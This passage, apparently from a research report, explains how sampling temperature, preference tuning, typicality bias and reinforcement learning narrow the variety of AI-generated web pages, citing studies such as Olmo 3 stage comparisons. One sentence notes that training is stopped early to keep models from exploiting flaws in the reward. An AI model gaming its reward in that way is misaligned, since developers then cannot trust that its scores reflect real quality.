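A low sampling temperature can have this effect without further training. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the model gives React 60% and plain HTML 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in React's favor. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 2.25 to 1, which gives React 69% of the pages. At 0.2 React gets 88%, and at 0.1 it gets 98%. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so plain HTML never appears, although the model still gives it a probability of 40%.

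Low temperature can't explain every case of repetition. Amazon's cloud service doesn't let customers lower Fable 5's temperature, so if the model repeats itself there, its probabilities must already be lopsided. Raising the temperature may not fix this kind of repetition. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls returned the same option when the prompt called for an even spread. For some prompts, the favoured option's odds were above a million to one. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which would still leave them above a thousand to one.

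### Choices that come as a set

The probability of a page is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an early choice such as React changes the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose a page that imports React has an 80% chance of using Tailwind, compared with 20% for a plain HTML page, and a page with both React and Tailwind has a 70% chance of using shadcn/ui. The table treats each choice as a single token and shows how lower temperatures change these invented probabilities.

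| Temperature | React | Tailwind, given React | shadcn/ui, given both | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% | 84% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.2, React's share rises by about half, while the share of pages with all three tools grows more than two and a half times. Anything else that shifts probability toward the most likely option in each choice, including further training, would have a similar effect.

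Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how a model's options narrow as it writes. Their "branching factor" is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. In Meta's Llama models, it usually fell as the text grew longer. They swapped the openings of texts and found that the decline is largely a general effect of a model continuing its own writing, and that unexpected material can reverse it for a while. A short opening in the style of a tuned model was also enough to narrow an untuned model's options.

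An import line at the top of a file might narrow the rest of a web page in the same way, though Yang and colleagues did not test front-end code. This narrowing would make pages alike when most of them share an opening, because a page with a different opening would narrow towards a different result.

### The target of preference tuning

Preference tuning can make the probabilities themselves lopsided. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the usual goal of this tuning and credits earlier researchers with the solution.

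Let x be the request and y one complete answer, such as the full code of a bakery page. The reference model gives this answer the probability q(y | x), and the tuned model gives it p(y | x). The reward r(x, y) is the score from the model that imitates raters. Tuning tries to maximise the average of the following quantity over the tuned model's own answers:

r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) )

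The logarithm is positive for any answer that tuning has made more likely, so subtracting it penalises moves away from the reference model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The positive number β sets the strength of this penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

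The best p follows from a balancing argument. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the average, so a little more probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. For answer y, its worth is

r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) − β

The final β appears because making an answer more likely also increases that answer's penalty. Setting this expression equal to one constant for all answers and solving for p gives the tuning formula:

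p(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here exp is the exponential function. Z(x) is the sum of q(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. When one compares two answers to the same request, Z(x) cancels out:

tuned odds = reference odds × exp( difference in reward / β )

Because the reward difference is in an exponent, a small difference can have an enormous effect. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

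Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects variety. Rafailov and colleagues say that it helps prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the optimal tuned model does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a design with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice. Training with the penalty preserves more variety than training without it, and how much more depends on β and the differences in reward.

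### From 60% of raters to 98% of pages

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives what the formula does when raters disagree. It assumes the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a bakery page with a grid of cards to one laid out like a newspaper. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the difference in reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Putting this into the tuning formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β:

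tuned odds = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the power is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 57.7. If the reference model had no preference between the two layouts, the tuned model would choose the card grid about 98% of the time. Their example starts from an 80% majority, which becomes 99.9999%. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling at a temperature of 0.1, except that it applies to the raters' opinions and training builds the result into the model.

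An exact tie would leave the reference model's odds unchanged, but a near-tie may shift them. If 52% of raters preferred the card grid, its share would be 69% with β at 0.1 and 99.97% with β at 0.01.

A small change in raters' preferences can also reverse the result. If 60% of the next group of raters preferred the newspaper layout, the next model would use it 98% of the time. Models with the same training cutoff could end up with opposite defaults this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did end up with opposite defaults on Prisma and Drizzle, but Amplifying's data doesn't show that this was the cause.

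Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating the majority preference can be useful. Raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in one of the datasets they used, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. A model that nearly always writes the card grid is therefore an improvement if the 40% who chose the newspaper layout were careless, but it fails to reflect their preferences if they had different taste.

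### A taste for the familiar

So far the argument has not required raters to prefer familiar designs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, citing psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before and can process easily. They call this preference typicality bias and measure an answer's typicality by the logarithm of its probability under the reference model:

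r(x, y) = true quality + α × log q(y | x)

The number α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which depends only on the request and cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the tuning formula produces the factor exp( α × log q(y | x) / β ), which equals q(y | x) to the power α/β. The formula already contains q(y | x) once, so the powers add up:

p(y | x) ∝ q(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true quality / β )

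Equally good answers have the same quality factor, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a reference model gives four equally good designs probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and that α equals β, so the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42. Dividing each by 0.42 gives about 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%. Typicality bias has raised the leading design's probability, but it can't change the order. If shadcn/ui was more likely than Mantine in the reference model, this bias alone could not have made Mantine the default.

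In the formula, q is the probability of one complete answer, not of a category such as "React pages", so the bias can favour a less popular technology if its pages are more stereotyped. For example, a reference model might write React pages 60% of the time, spread evenly over sixty different pages, and plain HTML pages 40% of the time, spread evenly over four templates. Each React page then has a probability of 1% and each HTML template 10%. At a power of 2, the HTML templates' combined share rises from 40% to 87%.

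To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under two large pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

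The α estimate of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, which for a long page is thousands of times larger. Ignoring this difference would give a power of 6.7 with β at 0.1. The odds give a better idea of the effect. In the Llama estimate, an answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher rating. If the reward model copied the raters exactly, tuning with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the model producing that answer rather than the less typical one by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

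Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller pretrained models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher likelihood in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This check is weaker because it did not match the answers for quality, so some of the preferred answers may have been both better and more typical. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality.

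### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tuned model can misrepresent raters' preferences even when the reward model describes them perfectly, so better information about what raters want would not solve the problem. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "preference collapse", the model virtually ignores a minority's preference.

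Without a penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

With a penalty, the reference model's bias also affects the result. Suppose the reference model writes the card grid 99% of the time and the newspaper layout 1% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer the newspaper. The tuned model would write the card grid 98.5% of the time with β at 1 and 63% of the time with β at 0.1, and almost never with β at 0.01. Weakening the penalty reduces the influence of the reference model's bias but exaggerates the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tuned model matches the raters when β is 1 and the reference model has no preference among the answers, but real reference models always have some preference.

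One experiment measured how lopsided reference models are by generating two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the answers' probabilities. The reference model often gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model was usually less one-sided. The cause is uncertain, but length is a likely factor. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a longer answer is usually far less likely than a shorter one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models favor one kind of design over another, because two card grids with descriptions of different lengths could also have very unequal probabilities.

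### Why a score for one page can't reward variety

A model that chooses the card grid half the time and the newspaper layout the other half gets an average reward midway between the rewards for the two layouts, so it can never score higher than a model that always writes the better one. This is true of any rule that scores pages one at a time, even one that rewards originality.

The penalty does depend on the whole distribution. Slocum and colleagues split it into a term that keeps the tuned model's answers likely under the reference model and an entropy term that favors spreading probability over many answers. Because β multiplies both terms, variety counts for little next to the reward at the usual small values of β. They propose weighting the two terms separately.

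Scoring answers one at a time also has this drawback in tasks with a correct solution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training on automatically checked answers often makes a model more likely to succeed in a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

### How a common answer gains from being common

The tuning formula describes where training would end, but variety can also disappear on the way. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, maximising the average reward can do this by itself, even when the surviving outcome is no better than the one that disappears. In an idealised model of training, the paper derives this equation for any two outcomes i and j:

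rate of change of log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

Here pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because a model produces its common answers more often during training, so more of its training signal comes from them.

Suppose a model writes working React pages 50% of the time, working Svelte pages 30% of the time and broken pages 20% of the time. A working page gets a reward of 1 and a broken page gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both kinds of working page have an advantage of 0.2. React's term in the equation is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and Svelte's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so React's lead grows even though its pages are no better. Solving the equation shows that by the time broken pages have fallen to 1%, React's share of the working pages has grown from 63% to 79%.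 The gap keeps widening after that, but more slowly, because the advantages shrink as failures become rare.

In the paper's equation, equal rewards make every advantage zero, so the odds of each outcome don't change. The equation therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. Collapse requires some worse outcomes or the random noise of real training, though training a model to write code usually involves both.

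In a small experiment, a program moved around a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Under standard training, the program found both early on but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time. The same could happen with web pages if there are more ways to write a working card grid than a working newspaper layout.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, on three kinds of puzzle with several valid answers. After standard training, the model found 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid answers. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the same group of attempts, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. Only the rewards changed, so the advantage common answers have in standard training probably caused much of the narrowing.

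This result seems to conflict with the tuning formula. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when two answers earn equal rewards, the formula leaves their reference odds unchanged for any value of β. If React pages start 15 times as likely as Svelte pages and both pass the same tests, that ratio should stay the same after training. A penalty should therefore undo the drift eventually, but real training may stop long before then. The puzzle experiments included a penalty, and standard training still missed most of the valid answers.

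### How well the assumptions fit web pages

The 98% in the two-layout example is the result of perfect training, which is rarely achieved. Developers often stop early, partly to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the training target itself is biased. The example also treats all card grids as equally good. But a very good newspaper page might get a higher reward than most card grids, and tuning would then make that page more likely.

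The starting point, the reference model, may also differ from the training data. It is usually a pretrained model that has since learned to imitate sample answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this step can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. If the reference model is more varied than its data, its most common choice would have a smaller lead for the later stages to magnify.

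Raters may also prefer something new. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rare answer becomes as likely as a common one when its extra reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. With β at 0.1, a design that is 60 times rarer than the default needs about 0.41 more reward, the advantage it would have if 60% of raters preferred it. With β at 0.01, 51% would be enough. A larger majority would make the rare design the new default, so rewarding each page separately for novelty could replace purple gradients with cream palettes on nearly every page.

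None of these researchers derived or tested their results for front-end code. This is a particular problem for typicality bias, because people judge a web page by how it looks, while the reference model's probability depends on its code. A page can look familiar but have unusual code, or the reverse. The car research by Landwehr and colleagues suggests that raters who see a page only briefly would favour a typical look, but nobody has measured α for websites. Researchers could measure it by showing people pairs of finished pages that work equally well and checking how often they prefer the one whose code a pretrained model assigns the higher probability.

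## Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning

The tuning formula predicts that preference tuning will magnify a model's most common choices. Researchers test such predictions by giving the same prompts to a model before and after tuning, collecting many answers from each version and comparing how much the answers vary.

Tuning usually takes several steps, so a good comparison includes a copy of the model saved after each one. The pretrained model, or base model, usually goes through supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and then preference tuning. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Researchers who compare only the base model with the finished one can't tell which step changed the variety of the output.

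### Early comparisons

Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied two of these steps separately. They trained models to summarise text and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of the summaries, in both wording and meaning, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025).

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's continuations formed a few distinct clusters, while the base model's were scattered. When Mohammadi steered the chat model's text away from its usual continuations, it returned to them. Mohammadi attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning,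 which could have had the same effect.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) has the same limitation but tests a newer model, Qwen3-14B. The base and tuned versions each answered 200 questions ten times, and the study grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the tuned model. Because the groups depend on wording, one answer phrased in ten ways could count as ten groups.

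### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines each step of post-training, using the copies of the Olmo 3 model that the Allen Institute for AI publishes from every stage. The researchers gave 13 versions of the model the same 15 tasks, including HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table follows the Instruct version, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

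| Stage | Average of 15 tasks | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 27% | 38% |
| After preference tuning | 39% | 23% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 34% | 23% | 24% |

On both coding tasks, most of the loss of variety came before preference tuning. The same was true across all tasks for Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Think kept 38% of the base model's variety after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning removed only another 4 percentage points.

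Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss of variety to the sample answers used in fine-tuning. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct was then fine-tuned from that version of Think on data from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. This is fairly good evidence that the sample answers matter, although the new data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning.

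These results are compatible with the tuning formula, whose reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. But they suggest that a reference model for code may already produce a narrow range of outputs, which leaves less for preference tuning to magnify.

Much of the variety lost on code consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Think's correct solutions were still quite alike in structure, but the figures quoted for Think and the base model come from different benchmarks. Both benchmarks specify what each function must do, so they leave much less room for variety than a request for a bakery page.

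Reasoning before answering might itself reduce variety. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip its reasoning. They report that accuracy on code fell sharply and variety did not recover on any task. That last claim is too broad, because in their own scores for news summaries, the fine-tuned Think's variety tripled without reasoning, from 0.083 to 0.249, though the summaries also became much worse.

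### Counting only what works

A base model can appear varied because it makes many different mistakes. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each write ten web pages for a bakery. The base model's pages all differ, but eight of them are broken. The tuned model's pages all work. Five are card grids, three open with one large photograph, and two resemble a newspaper.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
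|---|---|---|
| Different pages, working or not | 10 | 3 |
| Working pages | 2 | 10 |
| Different designs that work | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that two working pages differ | 100% | 69% |

The base model has more variety if one counts everything, but the tuned model offers more designs that someone could use.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real code. They took 108 programming contest problems and removed the goal, leaving a description of the input and an example. A model might, for instance, have to write a function that processes lists of four numbers, with no instruction about what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs, even if their code differed.

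By this measure, preference-tuned models from the Llama family produced more useful variety than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The gain over supervised fine-tuning alone was especially large for models trained with reinforcement learning. The preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than the supervised fine-tuned models did, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

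The overall score may be flawed because the formula for comparing two programs, as printed, treats a working program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's programs failed and the rest all did the same thing, the model would score about 0.52 out of 1. Some of the measured gain might therefore come from the mix of working and broken programs. This can't affect the comparison of valid programs.

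For someone who asks one model for ten ideas, the number of different working designs matters most, and preference tuning seems to increase it. The last row of the table matters more for explaining why published sites look alike, because owners don't publish broken pages. For that question, the finding about duplicates suggests that tuning narrows the range of designs.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the same program. Shypula and colleagues' main measure ignores how a program is written, so it would count a React page and a Svelte page that behave identically as duplicates. They also measured variety in code structure, which is closer to a choice of framework, and found that preference tuning reduced it substantially.

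*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was preference-tuned, the number of meaningfully different answers did not collapse, and sometimes rose. Meta had already preference-tuned that model, so the result shows that a further round need not narrow a tuned model. Although this can seem to contradict the idea of narrowing, it is little evidence about the effect of the first round.

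### Reinforcement learning on tests

Training models to pass tests might affect variety differently from training them to please raters. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained three models on three sets of programming problems and sampled 200 programs per problem. They measured similarity using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores superficial changes such as renamed variables.

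Le Bronnec and colleagues compared several ways of assigning rewards. The standard way rewards every correct program. Another rewards success within a group of attempts. In its simplest form, a correct program earns credit only if the group would have failed without it. If three of eight programs are correct, none earns credit, because removing any one still leaves two. A model therefore gains nothing by repeating a solution it has already found. The researchers also tried adding a reward for programs that differ from the rest of their group.

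| Reward | Problems where variety rose | Problems where it fell | Average change in variety (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct program | 36.1% | 57.2% | −0.046 |
| Success within a group | 66.9% | 32.4% | +0.123 |
| Correctness plus difference | 77.4% | 22.6% | +0.298 |

The standard reward made the programs only slightly less varied on average. The reward for difference raised first-attempt success by an average of 16.4 points, compared with 9.5 for the standard reward, so rewarding variety did not make the code less correct.

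Karouzos and colleagues found a similarly small effect in Olmo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A version trained on code tests kept 90% of the base model's variety on coding tasks, while one trained with more general rewards kept all of it. Another version, trained on code for longer, was more varied than the base model on HumanEval. These experiments are probably much smaller than the training behind commercial coding agents, so they don't establish how that training affects variety.

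Variety also affects how much a user gains by asking again. On HumanEval, the finished Think model solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but fewer within 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). According to Karouzos and colleagues, this is because Think tended to give the same answer again when its first one failed.

### What designers and voters reward

Tests can check whether a web page loads, but someone has to judge whether it looks good. Some of these judgments come from online arenas, where visitors vote on pages built by models. One such site, Design Arena, has hundreds of thousands of voters, according to *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Companies rarely publish their preference data, so it is unclear how much such votes influence their models.

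*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) used a more controlled vote. Ten coding products, including Lovable, v0 and Replit, built sites from the same 30 briefs, although Figma Make needed shortened versions. In 4,075 comparisons, 194 designers, developers and other professionals chose the site they would be more likely to deliver to a client, without knowing which product had made either one. Orchids came first, winning 67.5% of its comparisons, and Replit came last with 38.9%.

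Jung and colleagues observed that the lower-ranked products had "converged on generic templates", with the same blue buttons and repetitive card grids, while the leaders used distinctive typefaces and better images. Training on expert votes like these might push models away from the generic look. But the generic sites were also less interactive and adapted poorly to different screens. The experts may have been voting against those faults, and the study did not separate their effect from that of the generic look.

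The voters' experience could also have affected their votes. Only 11% had ever used an AI tool to make a website or app, so a look that regular users find overused may have been fairly new to the rest.

Choosing between two finished pages is also a crude way to use a designer's knowledge. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple (2025) collected about 1,500 annotations from 21 designers at a large technology company, who ranked pages, commented on them, sketched changes or edited them directly. The researchers turned the improvements into training pairs, with the improved page as the accepted answer and the original as the rejected one. Sketches and edits produced more agreement than rankings and improved the models more.

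Training on designers' edits may be less likely than training on rankings to favour one kind of page. When a designer fixes the spacing of a newspaper layout, both pages in the pair are newspaper layouts, so the model learns about spacing. But a vote between a newspaper layout and a card grid teaches it to prefer one whole design over the other. This is an inference from how the pairs work, and nobody has tested it by counting the designs that result from each method.

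The Apple study also shows how the range of designs can narrow before designers see any of them. The researchers asked a code model for pages in HTML, Tailwind and Font Awesome (a set of icons), so the designers never compared Tailwind with another way of styling. For each description, an automatic scorer kept the 8 highest-scoring of 32 pages. This removed obviously bad pages, but it could also have removed good ones that scored low because they were unusual.

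### Rewards computed from screenshots

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than designers can supply, so some researchers have an AI model score screenshots. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small code model this way in *WebGen-R1*. The model fills in parts of a fixed React template, and a program builds the site and takes screenshots. The reward is zero if the build fails. Otherwise, GPT-4o gives the screenshots up to 5 points for their design and how well they suit the request. The reward increases by 0.1 if the site runs without errors and by another 0.1 if the response is in the required format, so nearly all of the reward for a working site comes from GPT-4o's score.

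Three developers rated 101 of the sites, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the reward. That correlation could come mostly from agreement about which sites are good and which are bad, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o and the developers would agree about two good sites with different styles.

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* comes closest to showing a reward for the familiar AI look. GPT-5's score for a screenshot makes up 80% of the weight in the reward. The paper lists lighting, transparency and gradients as modern features that the judge should assess, but the printed scoring prompt is less specific. Its criterion is only whether a page is "visually appealing, modern, and professionally designed". The researchers wrote another prompt for a comparison experiment in which the judge read the code instead of seeing the page. That prompt describes gradient-coloured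 text favourably. It also sets a score below 50 out of 100 for pages with a poor framework or none, although it is unclear whether "framework" means a software framework.

Before this reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate pages written by GPT-5 and one other model. GPT-5 chose the better page for each request. WebGen-R1 likewise began by training on 600 examples from GPT-4.1. If Karouzos and colleagues are right about the effect of having few teacher models, these sample pages could narrow the range of a model's designs before training with screenshot-based rewards begins.

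Other projects reward a page for matching a particular design. *ScreenCoder* (2025) compares the blocks, text and positions on a generated page with those in a given screenshot. *WebVibe* (2026) gives half the reward for visual similarity to a reference site and half for working links and controls. Jiang, Xia and colleagues started each of its 31,542 training sites from the palette, typography and density of a real website, to avoid what they call "template homogeneity". Rewards of this kind don't favor card grids in general, because a card grid scores well only when the reference has one.

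WebVibe still gives a page no reward unless it loads in React, so a perfect Svelte page would score zero. In both WebVibe and WebGen-R1, the researchers chose React to make training manageable, much as Lovable chose it to make its product reliable. But training makes the choice part of the model, so it could persist even when someone uses the model without a template.

None of these projects shows how a visual reward changes the range of web designs a model produces. For image generators, there is some evidence that it narrows the range. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 20 people chose the model that best delivered the requested variety of light and dark tones. They picked the original model, FLUX, 26.7% of the time, and two versions trained on preference rewards 10.3% and 7.7% of the time. The paper also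 proposes its own remedy, which came first in this comparison, and images don't have to present practical information as web pages do, such as a menu or opening hours. Still, the result suggests that optimising a model for one judge's idea of a good picture might reduce the ‌variety of what it produces.

### Familiar designs of equal quality

None of these web-design studies tested whether raters or reward models prefer the more familiar of two equally good designs. The existing estimates of typicality bias and the best evidence on how reward models learn superficial preferences both come from studies of text.

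Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of written answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared people's choices between the two versions with those of preference models. The models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of cases.

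The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. Yet the preferences of reward models trained on this data differed from people's preferences about jargon more than half the time. Across the five features, the strength of a feature had a slight negative correlation with human preference (−0.12) but a positive correlation with a reward model's preference (+0.36). The models apparently learned to reward these features in themselves because they often accompany good answers.

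The same could happen with gradients. If skilled designers' pages in the training pairs happened to use gradients more often, a reward model might learn to score the gradient instead of the skill. Researchers could test this with the same method, and more cleanly than for text, because changing a line of CSS can replace a gradient with a plain colour while leaving every word and button in place. They could then compare the scores from people and from the reward model. Replacing a card grid with a plain list would test layout similarly.

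### A direct test for front ends

None of the before-and-after comparisons described here measured which framework a model picks or how it lays out a page. Olmo 3 would suit such a test because its versions from each training stage are public. Researchers could ask each version to build pages for several kinds of business, without naming a technology, and collect a few hundred answers per request. They should sample at a temperature of 1, not the 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues used.

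A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it might do better with a short project description followed by the start of a file than with a direct request. But a file called `App.jsx` implies React and one called `index.html` suggests plain HTML, so the model should generate the file name too. All versions of the model would need to receive the same text.

For each answer, a program would record the framework, component library, typeface and main colour, then open the page and compare its layout with the others. The researchers would report results separately for all pages and for working pages. If the base model already used React in nine out of ten working pages, the main cause would lie in pretraining. If React's share jumped after supervised fine-tuning, the likely cause would be the sample answers, and if it jumped after preference tuning, the likely cause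 would be the raters or the reward model.

Researchers would establish the cause more firmly by altering the preference pairs and retraining, as in the proposed test with indigo buttons. They could also repeat the same training with different random seeds. If the default library changed from run to run, chance alone might explain why sibling Claude models default to different libraries.

The main practical problem is that small models write few working websites. Before WebGen-R1's training, the 7-billion-parameter model it started from wrote sites that loaded only 31% of the time, even though that model had already been trained to follow instructions. A base model of the same size would probably do worse, so the researchers would need many more samples from it, or simpler pages.

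## Tests of whether models can build the less common thing

The simplest test of ability is to request a page built with an uncommon tool, such as Svelte, and check whether it works. If it does, something other than inability explains the model's usual choice. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, or the test may be faulty.

"Ability" can mean three things: writing valid code in a named framework, carrying out an unusual design that someone else has described (such as a bakery page laid out like an old newspaper), or coming up with a good unusual design without help. The third is the hardest to measure. Most of the evidence concerns the first, because a program can check whether code is valid.

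### Nine programming languages

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models, dating from July 2024 to June 2025, the same 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model had one attempt per problem in each of nine languages, and LeetCode's own system judged the programs.

DeepSeek-V3, the best of the models tested, solved 79.8% of the problems in Python, 75.7% in JavaScript and 71.2% in Rust. In Erlang and Racket, which have much smaller communities, it solved 24.3% and 20.8%. It solved 59% of the hard problems in Python and 5% in Racket.

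Most programs in the rare languages failed before their logic could be tested. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Racket programs, 2,184 failed to compile (turn from source code into something a computer can run), while only 94 ran and gave a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models saw too little of these languages in training.

That is probably the main reason, but their results also suggest a problem with the test. About a quarter of the same model's C++ and Java programs failed to compile, and about a quarter of its Python programs crashed. Such similar rates in three common languages point to a shared cause, perhaps answers that did not use the function name LeetCode required. If so, the same cause, rather than difficulty with Racket, would explain some of the Racket failures.

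### Six stacks, each with its own back end

Gu and colleagues also had coding agents build 17 small applications, such as a birthday reminder and a library system, in each of six stacks. A stack is the set of tools used to build a whole application, including its back end, which runs on a server. The agents were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both using Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, using GPT-5. The experimenter wrote no code and gave no advice, only pasting error messages into the chat until the application worked or the agent ran out of attempts.

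The agents completed most of the applications with React and the server framework Express, often within three attempts, and did about as well with Vue and Spring Boot. Many applications built with SolidJS, a less widely used alternative to React, and the Rust server framework Actix took more than five attempts or never worked. Applications built with Svelte and FastAPI also failed far more often than those built with the mainstream stacks.

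These results can't show that SolidJS was the problem, because each stack joins a front end to a different back end and database library. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that would at least start in another language, so the server might have failed to run while the SolidJS pages were fine. The Svelte result is slightly better evidence of a front-end weakness, because its back end uses FastAPI, a popular Python framework. A cleaner experiment would keep Express and swap only React for SolidJS or Svelte.

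Some attempts succeeded. The paper includes screenshots of a working course-selection system built with Svelte and FastAPI, and a parcel-pickup system built with SolidJS and Actix.

Gu and colleagues report that, in eight further tasks, mainstream stacks needed one or two rounds of correction and niche ones needed five to ten. The printed prompts don't quite match this summary, because two of the eight have a less common tool in the "mainstream" position (one has Rust there and Python in the "niche" position). The general pattern may still hold, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

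### Vue, Angular and plain HTML

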